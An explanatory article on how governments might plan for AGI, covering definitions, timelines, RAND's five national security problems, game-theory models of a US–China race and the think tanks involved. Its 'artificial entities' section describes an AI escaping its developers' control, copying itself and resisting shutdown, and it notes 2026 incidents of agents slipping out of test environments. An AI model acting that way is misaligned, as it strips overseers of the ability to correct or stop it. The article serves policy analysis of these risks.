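# National security planning for the arrival of AGI in the late 2020s

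## What it means to plan for AGI as a security contingency

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Leading AI companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and some national security analysts think they could succeed within a few years. These analysts want governments to prepare for AGI much as they prepare for wars and pandemics, by deciding in advance who would do what. Other analysts think AGI is too distant or too vague an idea to plan around.

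RAND, a nonprofit research organization that has long advised the US government on defense, has done much to bring the idea to officials. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a leading AI company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. The announcement was hypothetical, but he called the emergence of AGI plausible and argued that the consequences, from sudden new weapons to instability between states, were serious enough to plan for.

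### Competing definitions of AGI

Mitre defines AGI as human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. This definition doesn't specify how many tasks are required, which humans the system is compared with, or whether it must act on its own or only answer well when asked. Researchers and companies have settled these points differently, and the differences matter to planners.

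*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper scores AI systems on ten equally weighted abilities from a standard psychological model of human cognition, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. A system that scores 100% is AGI. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

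OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires autonomy and is based on performance at paid work.

Under the psychological definition, a system could count as AGI while doing nothing until a person types a request. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, points out that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out autonomous agency and do not say whether performance on request is enough. A planner using this definition would worry mainly about what a hostile state or a terrorist group might do with an unlimited supply of competent advice. Under OpenAI's definition, AGI systems run without close supervision and outperform people at most jobs. The planner then has to think about mass unemployment, rapid shifts in economic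 weight between countries, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it.

A planner who relies on either definition could miss a danger that comes before AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, one that can run a multi-stage cyber campaign against a power grid, and one that can carry out all AI research without human help. They also say that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited its usefulness. That is a fair point about an office assistant, but a system with the same limitation could still disable a power grid.

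The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarizes a meeting of about 80 officials, researchers and company representatives at the US Capitol in September 2025. Participants wanted to define AGI by what a system can do, but speakers described quite different capabilities: a vast supply of programmers limited only by computing power, a "deception machine" that keeps governments in a permanent fog of war, and a system that speeds up AI research itself. Defenses against mass deception have little in common with defenses against runaway AI research, so the choice of definition would determine much of a security plan.

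Congress has not settled on a definition of AGI either. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create a Pentagon committee on AGI, defined the term as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The word "potential" would have made it hard to say which advanced systems fell outside the definition. The version that became law that December, the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), took AGI out of the committee's name and dropped the definition, though the text still uses the term several times. The law instead directs the committee to prepare a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that now exist. Officials can start work on that policy without agreeing on what AGI is, but the law gives them no test for when it has arrived.

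### Contingency plans, forecasts and strategies

A forecast gives the probability of an event, often with a date. A contingency plan assumes the event has happened and sets out who would do what, with which powers and resources. A strategy sets aims and directs money and people toward them over years.

American law separates strategy from contingency planning. The U.S. Code's section on the *Secretary of Defense* requires the Secretary to produce a national defense strategy every four years, covering the military's priority missions, the gravest threats and the major investments of the next five years. The Secretary must also issue guidance for contingency plans, normally every two years and with the President's approval. This guidance must cover how commanders should divide the limited forces they already have, as well as plans for helping civil authorities in a "catastrophic incident",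 which could plausibly include an AI emergency inside the United States.

To answer Mitre's question about the million programmers, a contingency plan for AGI would name the official who calls the company, the body that checks whether the claim is true, and the person with authority to delay the model's release. It would also set out what the President tells allies in the meantime. A strategy such as "keep American companies ahead of China's" or a forecast such as "a one in ten chance by 2030" does not specify any of this.

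A government can forecast a threat well and still fail to plan for it. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that American policymakers could see many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but each time failed to plan for the hardest form those forces might take. The examples are persuasive evidence of the harm improvising can do, but weaker evidence for planning more, because Chorev and Predd picked them in hindsight. A fair count would also include the foreseeable disasters that never happened.

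### Why prepare for something unlikely

People usually prepare for an improbable event because the expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) can still be large. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a planner estimates a 5% chance of a severe AI emergency in the next five years. The emergency would cost the country $2 trillion without a plan and $1.5 trillion with one. Writing the plan, training staff and running exercises would cost $1 billion.

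- Without the plan, the expected loss is 5% of $2 trillion, or $100 billion.
- With the plan, it is 5% of $1.5 trillion, or $75 billion, plus the $1 billion spent, which makes $76 billion.

A $1 billion plan that would prevent a $500 billion loss has a net expected value of $24 billion, even if there is a 95% chance that the country never uses it. The break-even probability is the cost divided by the loss prevented, or 0.2%, so a skeptic who puts the chance of needing the plan at 1% and an enthusiast who puts it at 50% should both pay for it. RAND's Mitre and Predd reason in a similar way, without the arithmetic, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. They concede that dates, technical methods and consequences are all uncertain, but they treat human-level AI as a "technically credible possibility" and argue that assuming otherwise would leave the country with no ideas ready if it arrived.

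The least reliable number in the example is the $500 billion that the plan saves, because it assumes that planners know roughly what the emergency would look like. If "AGI arrives" could mean a cyberweapon, a collapse in employment or a system that resists being switched off, a plan written for one may do little for the others. If the plan saves only $10 billion, the break-even probability rises from 0.2% to 10%. A vague definition also makes the probability of AGI's arrival doubtful, because nobody can check a forecast if people would dispute whether the event had happened. Some of the skeptics whom the Federation of American Scientists cites hold that AGI is too incoherent a concept to deserve sustained attention from policymakers, and the break-even calculation supports their conclusion if the definition is vague enough.

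Expensive preparations are harder to justify. Suppose a government takeover of the leading AI companies would cost $100 billion and bring the same $500 billion saving. The break-even probability is now 20%, and at 5% the takeover would raise the expected loss from $100 billion to $175 billion. The skeptic and the enthusiast can no longer agree, because the decision depends on the forecast. Some preparations might also make the emergency more likely. If a crash program alarmed a rival into taking risks of its own, and this raised the probability from 5% to 8%, the expected loss would be $120 billion, not counting the program's cost.

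Participants at the Capitol meeting broadly agreed that uncertainty strengthens the case for early planning. This is true of cheap steps, especially no-regret measures, which are worth taking whichever forecast proves right, but not of government takeovers, crash programs or long halts in development.

### Why the late 2020s

Chorev and Predd warn of events that leaders could be forced to confront this decade, "if not during this presidential term", which ends in January 2029. Government planning is also slow. Section 1535 became law in December 2025, gave the Pentagon until April 2026 to set up its committee, and set a deadline of January 31, 2027 for a report. Under that schedule, Congress waits more than a year after the law's passage for findings, and a tested plan would take longer. Forecasters still disagreed widely in 2026, and a government that waited for them to agree could easily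 be too late.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose work points to early dates, revised its estimates in August 2026. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) centers on an "automated coder", an AI able to take over the programming work of an AI company. The forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they would not hold if a law, a war or a voluntary pause slowed the companies. The group also checked its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, which described superhuman AI arriving by the end of 2027, and judged that the world was moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, an event the scenario placed around the end of 2027, 33 months after its publication in April 2025, would come between spring 2028 and spring 2029. This is a simple extrapolation, not the group's own forecast, and progress may not be so regular.

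Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, has separate questions on "weakly general" and fully general AI, and its forecasters expect the weaker one sooner. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a fixed set of tests, including a conversation test and a school mathematics exam. A fully general system must pass a harder conversation test and be able to direct a robot in assembling a model car. Forecasters have to allow for delays, because neither question is conditional on development continuing at full speed.

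The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey conducted in April and May. Its very demanding definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, also gave an 80% chance and, on the same assumption, a median date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though combining medians only roughly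 indicates what any one expert believes.

Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 therefore comes from people forecasting different things. An AI could do all the programming at an AI company years before it could outperform the best accountants, lawyers and managers at an affordable price. The automated coder is the more relevant milestone for a planner worried about cyberattacks, since it comes close to Mitre's million programmers, while the institute's definition suits someone planning for mass unemployment.

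There is also some reason to doubt the later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress on three earlier benchmarks. In the spring survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. Still, errors in forecasting benchmarks a year or two ahead are weak evidence about whether machines will surpass people in every office job.

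Company leaders are not obviously better guides. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that as of January 2025 they saw a 25% chance of AGI by 2026. It says they have the best view of the next generation of models but did not make clear what they meant by AGI.

### Who would have to act

In the United States, a decision this serious would go to the President through the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy. In the council's Principals Committee, cabinet members and other senior officials prepare recommendations for the President. RAND simulates a meeting of this committee in its "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants have to recommend a response to an invented AI crisis.

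The committee would depend on others for facts. Intelligence agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency follow foreign governments and their AI programs. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department, tests the most capable American models. The Department of Defense, which has the most practice in writing contingency plans, would judge the military consequences. Think tanks such as RAND and the Federation of American Scientists develop scenarios and options that officials have little time to work out themselves.

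Private companies, rather than any of these bodies, are building AGI. Those that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. They raise the money, choose the research and decide when to release a model. Speakers at the Capitol meeting said that the gains from advanced AI were driven largely by private incentives and not by a coordinated state strategy. The US government had much more control over the atomic bomb. Private contractors helped to build it, but the Army ran the Manhattan Project, the Treasury paid for it, and the government owned the result and decided who could know about it.

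Even the definition of AGI is partly up to the companies. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit, a measure that would be almost useless to a defense official. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI "not a super useful term", and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles he published in April 2026 focus more on present-day problems than the 2018 charter did. The companies could also control the news of AGI's arrival. Mitre's scenario begins with a company's announcement, and how much the government knew beforehand would depend largely on what the company had chosen to tell it.

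## The five hard national security problems

Mitre used the million programmers to introduce five problems that AGI would pose for national security. He and his RAND colleague Joel Predd had published the list in February 2025, a month before his testimony. It covers wonder weapons, systemic shifts in national power, nonexperts who can make weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities with agency, and instability on the way to AGI. Mitre suggested using the list to check how the next National Defense Strategy dealt with each problem. He did not rank the problems or give probabilities for them, so planners can use the list to find gaps in the strategy but not to decide how much money to spend on each.

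### Wonder weapons

RAND uses the term "wonder weapon" for a capability that appears suddenly and gives its first holder a decisive military advantage. Mitre's main example is a "splendid first cyber strike", a phrase adapted from a Cold War term for a nuclear attack so complete that the victim could not hit back. In the cyber version, an AI finds unknown flaws in the software that an enemy's forces rely on, faster than the enemy can find and repair them. The attacker quietly gains access to many systems and then disables them together, including those the enemy would need to retaliate with a cyberattack.

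In a June 2025 talk, Mitre added a different kind of example, a tool that could accurately predict how complex situations would turn out. A government with such a tool might know in advance which threats a rival would give in to. Neither capability existed at the time.

For a wonder weapon to appear, one country would need a lead so large that rivals could not copy or block the new capability before its owner used it. Commanders would also have to trust a weapon that they could not fully test, since a rehearsal against the enemy's real networks would reveal it. And the advantage would have to hold outside cyberspace, because Mitre's example removes only the victim's ability to retaliate by cyberattack. A country whose networks have failed may still have nuclear missiles on submarines, and an attacker would have to be very confident that it would not be hit by those.

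### Systemic shifts in power

AGI could also change the balance of power without any single decisive weapon. Mitre argues from the history of military innovation that adopting a new technology matters more than making the breakthrough first. Britain pioneered aircraft carriers, for example, but by the early 1940s the American and Japanese navies had done more to build their way of fighting around them.

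Mitre expects AGI to affect some of the basic contests that underlie military power. One is between hiders and finders. If AI can sift satellite images and sensor data well enough to track mobile missile launchers, countries that depend on hiding them lose some of their protection. Another is between precision and mass, because cheap AI guidance could let an army have thousands of accurate weapons instead of choosing between many crude ones and a few good ones. AGI could also change how much a headquarters can usefully control and how much it should leave to units in the field.

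A shift of this kind could happen without a secret breakthrough, even if both the United States and China had AGI, as long as one of them made better use of it. Armed forces would have to change how they train, buy equipment and give orders, which they usually do slowly. RAND (2026) compares national competition in AI to a pentathlon, in which the race to develop AGI is only one event and others include turning AI into military power and adopting it across the economy. RAND also warns that accidents, misuse and social disruption could offset some of a country's gains from AI, so the fastest adopter would not necessarily come out ahead.

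According to the summary of Mitre's June talk, the first country to adopt AGI could gain a decisive strategic advantage. This claim blurs the distinction between systemic shifts and wonder weapons, which matters in practice because a defense ministry would prepare for a wonder weapon by watching for surprises and protecting its ability to retaliate, but for a systemic shift by reforming itself over several years.

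### Nonexperts and weapons of mass destruction

The third problem on Mitre's list is people who want to cause mass harm but lack the training. He describes AGI as a "malicious mentor" that could explain each step of making a weapon and adapt its advice to the person asking. His example is virulent malware, though most of the public debate concerns biological weapons. The danger comes from many people gaining a capability, rather than from one state alone having it, as with a wonder weapon. Deterrence also works poorly against people the authorities have not identified.

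For someone to build a weapon with an AI's advice, the AI's safeguards must fail or be absent, and the user must either receive correct instructions or be able to recognize the errors. The user must then obtain materials and do delicate physical work. Mitre acknowledges that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building one, but argues that the practical barriers are also falling, partly because AI agents can perform some tasks themselves.

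*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) measured how much AI helps with the physical work. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a working laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Seventy-six were randomly assigned to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The tasks used a harmless stand-in and together modeled reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

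The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

AI looks somewhat better on the smaller measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main result.

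The trial was also too small to reliably detect a moderate benefit. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks, but the actual rates were closer to 6%. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising completion from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models don't give novices a very large benefit, but they could still give a moderate one.

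Participants' habits help explain the modest benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is a better way to learn what healthy cells look like. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, errors that a novice would struggle to notice. Participants who used AI more did not get better results in cell culture, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

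Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. The laboratory was already equipped, which made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But newer AI tools built for biology make fewer errors in sequence analysis, and people are getting more practice with AI. The trial also had a fixed number of paid participants, so it could not measure whether AI would lead more people to try. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and also doubled the number of people who tried, there would be 2.8 times as many successes.

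In an earlier paper, also for RAND, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey (2025) reached a more alarming conclusion. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues from examples that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. This does not directly contradict the trial, because a model may be able to give adequate guidance that most beginners fail to follow. Together, the two findings suggest that the main worry for now is a determined person with some training.

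The evidence since then has been thinner. A September 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes that terrorists after the September 11 attacks only experimented with crude, low-lethality weapons of this type, and that fear of something worse helped lead the United States to invade Iraq. It argues that the danger is more real now because terrorists are often well educated, and because AI and synthetic biology could let them make pathogens that earlier militants could not. It finds today's warnings more credible because they come from AI industry leaders rather than politicians. Those leaders know their models well, but their warnings cannot replace a trial with newer models.

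### Artificial entities

The fourth problem can arise without a hostile human. Mitre imagines an AGI with programming skills advanced enough to "break out of the box" in which its developers run it and act across the internet. It might be misaligned, meaning it operates in ways its designers did not intend. An AI pursuing almost any goal also has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. If it acted on that reason, humans could lose control of it.

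An AI system could become an independent power only if its goals differ from its operators' in some way that matters, it can escape their control, and it can find enough computing power to keep running. Incidents with autonomous AI agents in 2026 made escape less hypothetical, but a system that slips out of a test environment for a few days is still far from being an independent power.

In Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher's starting point is to take the idea of an independent actor literally. Simon Goldstein applies a bargaining model that political scientists use to explain wars between states. War is costly, so two sides that agree about their chances should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose an AI and a government dispute resources worth 100 units, each has a 50% chance of winning, and fighting would cost each side 10. Each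 expects 40 from war, so any division that gives both at least 40 is better. If the AI instead estimates its chance of winning at 80% while the government still believes in 50%, the AI expects 70 from war and the government 40. They would need 110 units to satisfy both, and there are only 100. (The numbers are invented.)

Goldstein argues that such misjudgments are especially likely between humans and AI, because people struggle to measure what an AI can do or interpret how it works, and because the two analyze information differently. Promises would also be hard to rely on. His model applies only to an AI with settled aims and something to bargain over, which is a demanding assumption. A misaligned system could do great damage without being anything like a state. Still, the model gives planners a reason to invest in measuring AI capabilities, even if they doubt that AI has intentions.

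### Instability on the way to AGI

The remaining problem could arise even if AGI is never built, because it depends on what governments believe. Mitre compares the pursuit of AGI to the nuclear arms race and argues that perceptions of AGI's feasibility could become as important as the technology itself.

If Chinese leaders believed that the first country with AGI would dominate the others, and that an American company was a year away from it, waiting would look more dangerous to them than acting. They could cut safety testing to catch up, sabotage American data centers or, in the extreme case, attack. American leaders who foresaw this would have reason to hide their progress and strengthen their defenses, but those precautions would look to Chinese leaders like preparations for using an advantage. This could lead to war even if both sides were wrong about AGI.

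The race is so dangerous because of the belief that the winner's lead will last. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that an all-out race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring advantage poses serious risks to the United States itself. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, divides the contest into phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it alone, and both have it. CNAS adds that the phases may blur if AGI's arrival is neither a single event nor something outsiders can observe. A rival might then act on a guess about the current phase.

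### Which problems the million programmers would raise

Mitre's hypothetical company announced a million programmers. If they worked around the clock at human speed, they would do 168 million hours of work in a week, which would take one person working 2,000 hours a year about 84,000 years. That much skilled labor could create each of the five problems, depending on who had it and how they used it.

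| Problem | How the programmers could cause it | What else would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A government uses them to break into an enemy's military networks all at once | The enemy has no comparable workforce repairing the flaws |
| Systemic shifts | One country's armed forces and industries rebuild their software in months | These organizations also change how they work |
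| Nonexperts | A criminal group rents a hundred of them to write malware | The company's safeguards and checks on customers fail |
| Artificial entities | Some of them escape from the company's network and copy themselves | Their goals differ from their operators', and they find computers to run on |
| Instability | A rival government acts on the announcement | The rival thinks it has little time, whether or not the claim is true |

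The problems would start at different times. Instability could begin within hours of the announcement, because rivals would hear the news before anyone had checked it. The model could escape as soon as the company runs it internally, perhaps weeks before the announcement. Criminals would have to wait for a public release or steal the model, and a systemic shift would take years.

Mitre says the new workforce could disrupt the balance between attack and defense in cyberspace, but doesn't say which side would gain. Programmers who can find flaws in an enemy's software can also repair flaws in software at home. The result would depend partly on whether the company's first customers were hospitals and power companies or an intelligence agency, and on how quickly those customers installed the repairs. The most useful question for an official to ask the company might therefore be who already has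 access.

### When easing one problem worsens another

In his June 2025 talk, Mitre stressed that progress on one problem may undermine progress on others. The clearest case is a race to get a wonder weapon before a rival does. The race leaves less time for safety tests, which makes loss of control more likely, and it alarms the rival, which increases instability.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models this with game theory. It begins by treating the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Cooperation yields the most economic growth, but the model predicts that the two countries will sabotage each other.

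An example with invented payoffs shows why. If neither country sabotages the other, each gains 3. If only one does, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. If both do, each gains 1. Each country gains more by sabotaging, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of nothing), so both do it and each gains 1 instead of 3.

Countries deal with each other repeatedly, which can sustain cooperation in textbook versions of the game. Suppose the game repeats every year and any sabotage ends restraint for good. A country that cheats gains 1 extra this year and loses 2 in every later year, so a patient government holds back. If a wonder weapon raises the reward for successful sabotage from 4 to 10, cheating gains 7 extra at once, and the later losses take four years to exceed that. A country that has won decisively may never suffer those losses. In the RAND analysis's models, even repeated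 play makes competition and instability worse, as do wonder weapons and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes.

A separate RAND report weighs the gains from being first against the risks of uncontrolled AGI, misuse by nonexperts and war between great powers. It also finds that incentives favor faster development. Both models' results depend on the payoffs the modelers chose, and the second model leaves out much of the real race, as its report acknowledges. The models show that the trap is possible under plausible assumptions, but they cannot show that Washington and Beijing are in it.

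The debate on export controls involves the same tension. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argues that American cybersecurity depends on maximizing the lead over China in AI, and wants tighter limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. The NonZero Newsletter replies that China would have more reason to strike first if the American lead, estimated at seven months, persisted or grew as AI approached the power to dominate. A larger lead can both reduce the danger of a Chinese wonder weapon and increase the danger of a pre-emptive Chinese attack. How to weigh these dangers depends on how likely a wonder weapon is.

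One of Mitre's own recommendations involves a tradeoff of this kind. Mitre wants the government to understand the technology, prepare for contingencies and experiment with military uses, including possible routes to a wonder weapon. Such experiments would make a surprise less likely, but they would also give Chinese officials who learned of them a good argument for a program of their own.

Another conflict concerns who may use the best AI models. Tight restrictions would keep the models from terrorists but slow the broad adoption on which national power may depend. Publishing them freely would speed adoption but make them available to everyone, including terrorists.

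### Conflict and cooperation with China

In a RAND paper of August 2025, Michael Chase and William Marcellino examined how the five problems affect relations between the United States and China. RAND's newsletter *Reducing AI Risks* (2025), which presented their work, reports that AGI in either country's hands could make conflict more likely, but could also give both governments reasons to cooperate on reducing risk. Some cooperation would benefit both sides, but it would take deliberate diplomacy.

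*America First Meets Safety First*, a commentary in AI Frontiers, distinguishes the interest that the United States and China share in human survival from their diverging interests over relative gains and the distribution of power. By this distinction, wonder weapons and systemic shifts push the two countries toward conflict, because one side's gain is largely the other's loss. AI systems beyond anyone's control and nonexperts with biological weapons push them toward cooperation, because a runaway system or an epidemic that started in one country could reach the other.

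Instability gives both governments a reason to talk, because both would lose from a war that neither wanted. But a government that thinks it is ahead has little reason to accept limits, and one that thinks it is behind may suspect that the offer is a trick.

Even shared dangers are hard for rivals to work on together. A test that shows whether a model can help make a pathogen also shows how capable the model is, and a technique that makes AI agents more controllable also makes them more useful to an army. CNAS expects rivalry and the need for coordination to remain in constant tension, and advises policymakers to manage that tension rather than choose one over the other. This seems right, so cooperation will probably begin with narrow matters where neither side has to reveal much, such as warning each other of an escaped system.

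### Whether the list is complete

Other analysts identify dangers for which Mitre and Predd have no separate heading. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents conflicting views on where the main danger lies, and damage to social cohesion is among the candidates. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report on a workshop held by the Canadian think tank CIGI, includes global tyranny, economic decline and the displacement of humans from decision-making.

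Economic disruption is the more obvious gap. Small Wars Journal's *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (2025) points out that earlier automation mostly hurt workers with less skill and education, and cites an estimate that it eliminated 400,000 jobs between 1990 and 2007, or about 24,000 a year. AGI could displace lawyers, managers and engineers, and far more quickly. The article argues that this could cause the state to break down violently in a country already under political stress. Civil war is a far more extreme outcome than unemployment, and there is no evidence yet on whether AGI would lead to it. But a government facing mass unrest would have less attention and money for every other problem on the list.

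The other gap is the concentration of power at home. The essay Keep The Future Human argues that AGI would probably put vast economic, social and political power into a few hands, possibly more than nation-states now have. Rulers have always needed other people to fight, collect taxes and run offices, and those people can refuse. A president or company whose AGI did this work would need far less consent. Mitre's five problems involve a foreign state, a malicious individual, a machine or a race between rivals, but none covers an American official or executive who uses AGI against the country's own institutions.

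The best argument for RAND's list is that it was meant for defense officials, and a list of everything AGI might upset would not help them set priorities. Unemployment is the responsibility of other departments until it weakens the country. It then counts as a systemic shift, because economic strength is one of the instruments of national power. This answers the economic objection reasonably well. RAND's pentathlon similarly treats adoption across the economy as one of the national races and social disruption as a downside.

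The five headings omit the concentration of power. A seizure of power by an official or a company would be a national security emergency by any ordinary definition, and it could happen while the country's position abroad was improving. The omission also affects how planners judge remedies. Putting all advanced AI into one secret government project might keep it away from terrorists and help the United States stay ahead of China, but whoever ran the project could use it to take control of the government. An official who checked the proposal against the five headings would not find that danger listed.

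## The think tanks that study the geopolitics of AGI

The list of five problems came out of the Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, a research program that RAND launched in December 2023. Mitre and Predd focused it on one question, how the US government should respond if AGI emerges, and brought in economists, diplomats, philosophers and regional experts as well as technologists. Several other research organizations now work on the same question, though most treat AGI as one topic among many.

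### RAND's center and the people who run it

The initiative was still part of a larger RAND center on technology and security in September 2025, when RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House published the papers by Kreps and colleagues. By the end of that year, the initiative had become its own center.

RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* divides its work into four parts: framing, strategy, planning, and the "Day After AGI" exercises. The framing researchers try to move the debate beyond definitions to practical consequences. The strategy researchers look for ways to keep relations between states stable before and after AGI arrives. According to RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, the planning researchers study which safeguards, if any, could constrain a superintelligent system, and which investments would pay off even if a given risk never appeared.

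Joel Predd directs the center, according to RAND's list of its leaders, and several of his closest colleagues came from government. Emma Borden, the associate director, worked in the Pentagon's policy office from 2021 to 2025, including as principal director for Russia, Ukraine and Eurasia. Matan Chorev, who wrote with Predd about assuming the worst, was second in command of the State Department's policy planning staff. He has led the center's parent division since March (RAND, 2026). Jim Mitre ran the 2018 National Defense Strategy and advised the deputy secretary of defense on AI. He now leads all of RAND's US-based research, a post to which he was appointed in January (RAND, 2026). These careers probably help explain why the center approaches AGI through cabinet meetings and crisis playbooks.

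The center publishes short papers for officials, exercise reports, and a Substack newsletter for rougher ideas. It also produces recorded talks, such as Mitre and Predd's *The Geopolitics of AGI* (2026), and strategy papers, such as Predd, Baker and colleagues' *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026).

### What other organizations have published

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a nonprofit that makes recommendations on technological competition with China. In January 2025, its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* laid out a plan for winning an AGI race. It recommended several simultaneous "moonshot" programs modeled on the Manhattan Project, and an AGI computing cluster on a military base near Washington with a general in charge. It also recommended that the National Security Council prepare options for destroying, disrupting or delaying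 AGI systems that a rival had turned against the United States.

SCSP told the transition team that the next level of AGI was expected that same year. SCSP divided AGI into levels, and the lower ones arrive long before a machine matches people at everything, so the claim was less startling than it sounds.

CNAS has published work on both sides of the debate over whether AGI deserves officials' attention. In July 2025 its site carried *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary from The Center Square that praised the White House's AI Action Plan for leaving out "AGI", a term it called arbitrary. That November, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) presented managing AI risks as a way to strengthen American leadership. In August 2026 CNAS published a full report on AGI and the rivalry with China.

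CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without taking a position on whether it will come, and examines what would follow for the United States and China. CNAS concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. If that is right, an American plan that assumes an all-out Chinese race for AGI is mistaken. CNAS still recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and running an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing it.

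The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large Washington think tank, studies AI more broadly. Its *Wadhwani AI Center* covers governance, economic competitiveness and national security, and many of the center's events follow the policy news. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists two events with Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, including one on the AI Action Plan. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a smaller Washington group, also work on the security consequences of advanced AI.

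Perry World House and RAND commissioned papers from political scientists and AI policy experts on how a race to AGI might affect stability between states. Mitre, Predd and Borden were three of the five editors, so the collection is better seen as an extension of RAND's program than as an independent check on it.

Think tanks outside the United States do similar work. The CIGI workshop in Canada had an unusually direct link to officials because the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted it in spring 2025 (details are in *AI National Security Scenarios*). RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, written by researchers from several European institutions and MIT, urges the president of the European Commission to order an official report on preparing for AGI. It says AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

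### How the work reaches officials

Testimony such as Mitre's is the easiest route to trace, because Congress publishes it. CSIS says it frequently advises officials of both parties in private briefings, but outsiders cannot tell what those officials did with the advice.

RAND's exercises let officials work through a crisis themselves. Girven, who helps run the program, reported in October 2025 that it had held 52 sessions on nine scenarios over the past year, for a total of more than 1,400 hours of participants' time. Each session lasts two hours, so the average attendance was about 13 people. RAND now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

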